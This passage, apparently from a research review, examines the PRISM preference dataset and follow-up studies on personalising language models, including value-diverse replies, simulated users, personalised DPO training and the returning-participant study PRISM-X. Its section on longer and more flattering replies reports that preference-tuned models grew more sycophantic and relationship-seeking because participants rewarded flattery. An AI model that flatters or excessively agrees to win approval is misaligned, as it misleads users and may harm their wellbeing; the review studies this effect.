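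The more original change is to the replies. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, one reader may want an answer that draws on faith and another a secular one. When all four replies are secular, the data can't show the first reader's preference. The Community Alignment paper tested whether this happens in PRISM, using two broad dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

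The team kept PRISM's opening prompts and original replies but discarded the participants' scores. Instead, GPT-4o picked whichever reply better matched a chosen value, such as traditional values. The team then tried to steer Llama models towards that value with four common methods, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models beat the original models only about half the time, which is roughly the rate expected by chance.

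For comparison, the team had a single Llama model write four replies to each prompt together, instructing it to make them represent diverse values. Models fine-tuned on those replies won about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o, the judge, agreed with human labels on 86% of test pairs for one dimension and 78% for the other, but it judged both sets of replies, so its errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference. PRISM's replies didn't vary enough on these dimensions, and the dataset may understate how much people and groups disagree.

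A separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries supports this interpretation. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, and participants chose among replies selected to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, which is another reason not to treat a national average as a description of what a country's people want. The usual English replies of 21 more recent models matched only 41% of people's positions on the two dimensions.

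Community Alignment shares some of PRISM's limits. Its annotators were paid workers on a data-labelling platform, and the team balanced the national samples only on age, gender and ethnicity. It also covers far fewer countries than PRISM, with none in Africa. For most conversations, three of the four opening replies were written to differ in their values, which makes disagreement easier to detect but may exaggerate how much it matters with an ordinary chatbot. Having more languages also complicates comparisons between countries, because French and Brazilian annotators who choose differently have usually read the replies in different languages.

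## Tests with simulated users and with returning participants

Each rating in PRISM applies to one reply. If a newly trained model answers a participant's old question about abortion, the new answer has no score, even though the participant scored four other answers to the same question. Measuring held-out accuracy avoids this problem because it only tests predictions about replies that already have scores. But a model that picks the better of two old replies 65% of the time may not help a chatbot write better new ones, which are all its users see. To test new replies, researchers need either the participant's judgement or a substitute for it.

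### Substitutes for the participant

The easiest substitute is to compare wording. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) tested a method that infers a short list of numbers from a few of a person's past exchanges and uses it to adjust the model. The paper scored the output on PRISM with ROUGE-1 and METEOR, which measure how far its wording overlaps with a reference answer for that person, and with a third score called Content Personalization. With one past exchange, the method scored 0.308 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.293 for the same model with the exchange pasted into its prompt and 0.256 with no information about the person. With eight exchanges, the pasted prompt came within 0.004 of the method's score on ROUGE-1 and was slightly ahead on Content Personalization.

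Word overlap is a weak test of whether someone would like a reply. A reply that suits a participant better than anything a 2023 model wrote will score badly if its words differ from those in the reference reply. Some of the gain from a single exchange may also come from showing the model how long the reference replies tend to be.

Simulated users are the more common substitute. A researcher puts a participant's PRISM profile into a prompt, tells a language model to act as that person, and has it choose between replies. PERSONA, a testbed by Castricato and colleagues, expanded PRISM with model-generated judgements of this kind. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes PERSONA's judgements as highly correlated with human preferences. But a model can achieve a high correlation by predicting what most people like, without capturing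 the individual differences that personalisation depends on.

Shenfeld and colleagues used PERSONA's protocol because their own method could not run on PRISM alone. Like LoRe, the method treats each person's taste as a weighted mix of a few shared scoring functions. It derives those functions from patterns of agreement between people, using a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of replies. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so almost every column would have a single entry. The team therefore added synthetic judgements until each prompt had 50.

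On this expanded dataset, the method's replies beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from a new simulated user, and 80.2% of the time after ten. Replies guided by the participants' own written instructions won 61.9% of the time. A language model again judged the replies, so these figures measure how well the method learns the tastes of simulated users. If the simulation exaggerates a trait in someone's profile, a method that learns the exaggeration will score higher.

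The team also ran a test with 28 human volunteers, who preferred the personalised replies to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time (95% interval 57–77%). But the scoring functions came from a different, fully synthetic dataset, so the result is only weak evidence about PRISM. The volunteers also never saw replies tailored to somebody else, so some of the wins could reflect changes that most people would have liked.

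Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) were more cautious and did not use PRISM to score the text generated by their method, *Drift*. The method prompts a small model for a trait, such as being concise or emotional, and measures how much likelier this makes each of a person's preferred replies. It weights about 40 such traits for that person and uses the strongest to nudge a larger model's choice of words. To score the new text, the team wanted a reference reward model for each person, trained on far more data than the method itself would see. By their count, PRISM has only 19.5 examples per person, which they considered too few. They instead built a synthetic dataset with an average of 7,645 GPT-4 judgements per persona, on which the method's replies beat the default ones 61–63% of the time.

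For PRISM, Kim and colleagues tested predictions for six participants with more than 50 pairs each and presented case studies of text generated by their method. One participant asked about the American Civil War and preferred a reply that offered to explain the differences of opinion over one that disclaimed any opinion. The method's new reply called the topic sensitive and complex and asked which aspects interested the participant. Nobody could ask the participant whether this reply was better. Kim and colleagues call this a major obstacle for the field, since a proper evaluation would require the same people to return.

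### The people who came back

*PRISM-X* brought back 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants in September 2025, about 22 months after the original study. They compared four models without knowing which was which. The task took 52 minutes on average, and participants earned £12 an hour.

The returning group resembles the original one in gender, ethnicity and education, so it keeps the skews described earlier. It is somewhat older, with the share aged 55 or over rising from 20% to 26% and the share aged 18 to 24 falling from 20% to 15%. Only 14 people born in Asia came back.

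Participants who returned could still differ from those who did not, even though their demographics matched. People who enjoyed the first study or rated more carefully may have been more likely to return. Everyone compared all four models, so a group that was generous or harsh overall would not favour any one of them. But careful raters also provide cleaner training data, so personalisation might work less well for the 970 who did not return.

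Participants used AI much more by the second study. The share using language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. Their stated preferences changed much less. When shown the instructions for an AI that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences. When allowed to edit it, 47% did, mostly with small changes. Of the 20 themes into which the team sorted the contents, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants. The 92% figure may overstate how stable preferences were, because showing people their own words probably encourages them to agree. It also reflects stated preferences, which predicted participants' ratings only weakly in the original study.

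### Pooled and personalised training

Three of the four models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The first was that model with no further training. The second, the pooled model, had further training on the PRISM preferences, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model itself so that it becomes likelier to write the preferred reply and less likely to write the rejected one. For a preferred reply *a* and a rejected reply *b*, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

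loss = −log σ(β [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability the starting model gives it, and β is a constant, which the team set to 0.5. At the start the two models give the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of *a* and halves that of *b*, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.41.

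The third model used personalised DPO, or P-DPO. A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words), each represented by a list of numbers. P-DPO puts ten extra tokens in front of each participant's message, and training sets their numbers directly, so they don't correspond to any words. Each person's ten tokens are a weighted mix of ten shared sets, which lets people with few ratings borrow from others. The loss has a personal and a generic part:

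P-DPO loss = α × loss(with the person's tokens) + (1 − α) × loss(with generic tokens)

With α at 0.5, the two parts have equal weight. The generic part trains the model on what people like in general, which it can also apply to users it has not seen. The personal part trains it to use any additional information in a participant's own tokens.

The fourth model had no further training and received a description of the participant in its prompt. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of this model. Each version used either the 8B model or a 70B one, and the description contained either demographic details alone or those details plus a GPT-4o summary of the person's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings.

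### What participants preferred

Each participant had four rounds of conversation. Three repeated the original types (unguided, values and controversy), and the fourth was a new type on emotional wellbeing. In each round, the participant wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four models, and picked a favourite. The participant then talked with all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each from 0 to 100.

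In the table, "relative" figures show how often participants put a model first compared with the untuned one. The adjusted rows estimate what these figures would be if all the models had written equally long replies.

| | Personalised | Pooled | Untuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening reply | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Relative to untuned | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Relative, adjusted for length | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.98 |
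| First in final ranking, relative | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Relative, adjusted for length | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rating, difference from untuned | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Difference, adjusted for length | +3.26 | +2.54 | 0 | −1.96 |

The personalised model clearly beat the untuned one, but most of the improvement could come from learning what nearly everyone likes, because the personalised model had learned from thousands of other people's ratings as well as the participant's own. The pooled model learned from the same ratings, with the same starting model and settings, and lacked only the personal tokens. The gap between the personalised and pooled models therefore measures the effect of individual tailoring.

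That gap is small. In the final rankings it was not significant (p = 0.31), and under the team's statistical model of the full rankings, the personalised model has a 51% chance of beating the pooled one. In the opening choices, the gap was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). In the ratings, the gap was significant, at 1.46 points out of 100.

Even the 1.46-point gap depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of a reply, and the pooled model had the most hardware errors. A failure on the first turn lowered a model's score by about 56 points. The gap between the two models is 4 points without correction and 1.46 after a statistical adjustment for errors. When the team instead dropped the affected conversations, the gap was 0.9 points, and it fell to 0.4 when they dropped every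 participant who had seen an error. The original estimate has a standard error of 0.68, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The personalised model's lead in the opening choices held up better under the same checks.

This fits the null result on personal reward directions described earlier, but it doesn't prove that tailoring is useless. The tokens came from fewer than 50 ratings per person on average, made two years before the test. *PRISM-X* also suggests that the pooled model may already be somewhat personal. If people who ask about religion tend to want a certain kind of answer, a pooled model can learn to give it whenever religion comes up, and people who return to their old topics will benefit without any tokens. A sharper test would have given some participants the personalised model with someone else's tokens.

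Prompting did worse than no personalisation. Participants rated the 70B versions 6 points lower than the 8B ones, while the kind of description made little difference. The team cautions that it used small open models and unoptimised prompts, and that prompting probably works better with leading commercial models. The result therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence against the custom instructions and memory features of today's chatbots.

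Participants were also warier of personalisation that relies on inference. They rated various methods on usefulness, comfort and how much control the user would have. Methods that learn from written instructions or ratings averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer things about people from demographics, chat histories, psychological traits or physical reactions averaged 53.

### Longer and more flattering replies

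Much of the tuned models' lead comes from length. Their opening replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the untuned model and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would pick a reply by a factor of 1.57. At that rate, the 49-character gap (about eight words) between the tuned and untuned models would lead participants to pick a tuned reply 1.25 times as often as an untuned one. The pooled model's actual advantage was 1.31. The original PRISM ratings were also higher for longer replies, so training on them would be expected to have this effect.

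*PRISM-X* argues that the personalised model's remaining advantage over the untuned one suggests a benefit from individual tailoring. The comparison with the pooled model only partly supports this. After adjustment for length, the two tuned models are level in the final rankings and 0.7 points apart in the ratings, but the personalised model keeps its lead in the opening choices. The opening choices are better evidence for separating preference from length, because people write more to a model they like, which makes their conversations with it longer.

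The team also had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 for several traits. Compared with the other two, the tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend, such as by claiming shared experiences) and 0.46 higher on specificity (concrete advice that fits the user's situation). With length and the other traits held constant, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 higher for each point of sycophancy and 1.1 higher for each point of relationship-seeking.

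Multiplying each trait's rise by its reward gives a rough estimate of its contribution: 2.2 points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. Specificity, which is benign, contributed most, but nearly half of the total came from traits that may be bad for people in the long run. These are correlations, and the team checked the trait scores mainly by having GPT-5.4 repeat the scoring, which tests consistency more than accuracy. A few minutes of conversation also can't show whether a more flattering model harms anyone. The results do show how flattery could build up, with people rewarding it slightly, training increasing it, and people rewarding the new model for it again.

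### GPT-4o in the participants' place

The team then repeated the experiment with simulated users, which directly tests the substitutes described above. GPT-4o played each participant, using the person's demographics, description of their values and instructions for an AI. In one version, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations on the assigned theme before ranking the models.

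Both versions recovered the broad order of the models. Their estimated strengths for the four models correlated at 0.98 or higher with those from the human rankings, although a high correlation can easily arise with only four points. The version given the real conversations got the large gaps between models right, but it wrongly ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, a small gap that measures individual tailoring.

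GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals. It named the participant's favourite in 40.1% of trials when it read the real conversations and in 32.3% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing. Always naming the personalised model would have been right in about 31% of trials, so simulated users that held their own conversations, as they must when no human has talked with the model, did barely better than a guess that ignored the person. Giving them the participant's real opening message didn't help.

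People aren't perfectly consistent either. In 68.8% of trials, the model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first, and the team treats this as a realistic ceiling for the simulator. Participants made both judgements in the same sitting, so their consistency over a week or a month would probably be lower, which would make the simulator's shortfall smaller.

Part of the problem was a bias towards whichever model came first. The software shuffled the order each time, so position should have made no difference. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. Human participants slightly favoured the last model, ranking it best 28.6% of the time. Shuffling spreads the bias evenly over the four models, so it largely cancels out in the averages but still distorts individual rankings. A simulator can therefore seem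 reliable for comparing models but be nearly useless for checking whether a reply suits a particular person.

The simulated users, played by GPT-4o, tended to bring up stock debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while real participants raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent news. On ten-point scales, GPT-5.4 rated the simulated users higher on average for sycophancy (3.4 against 1.2) and much lower for natural writing (2.3 against 7.3). The models were more opinionated and more sycophantic overall when responding to simulated users. When a real participant became more flattering, the tuned models' replies tended to become more flattering as well, but with simulated users they became slightly less so, which means a developer testing for escalating flattery with these simulated users would miss it.

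The team acknowledges that its simulator, a 2024 model with a profile in its prompt, was simple. Newer methods that train a model to imitate people's behaviour might be more accurate. The team has released both the simulated and the human conversations, so others can compare a better simulator with the same 530 people.
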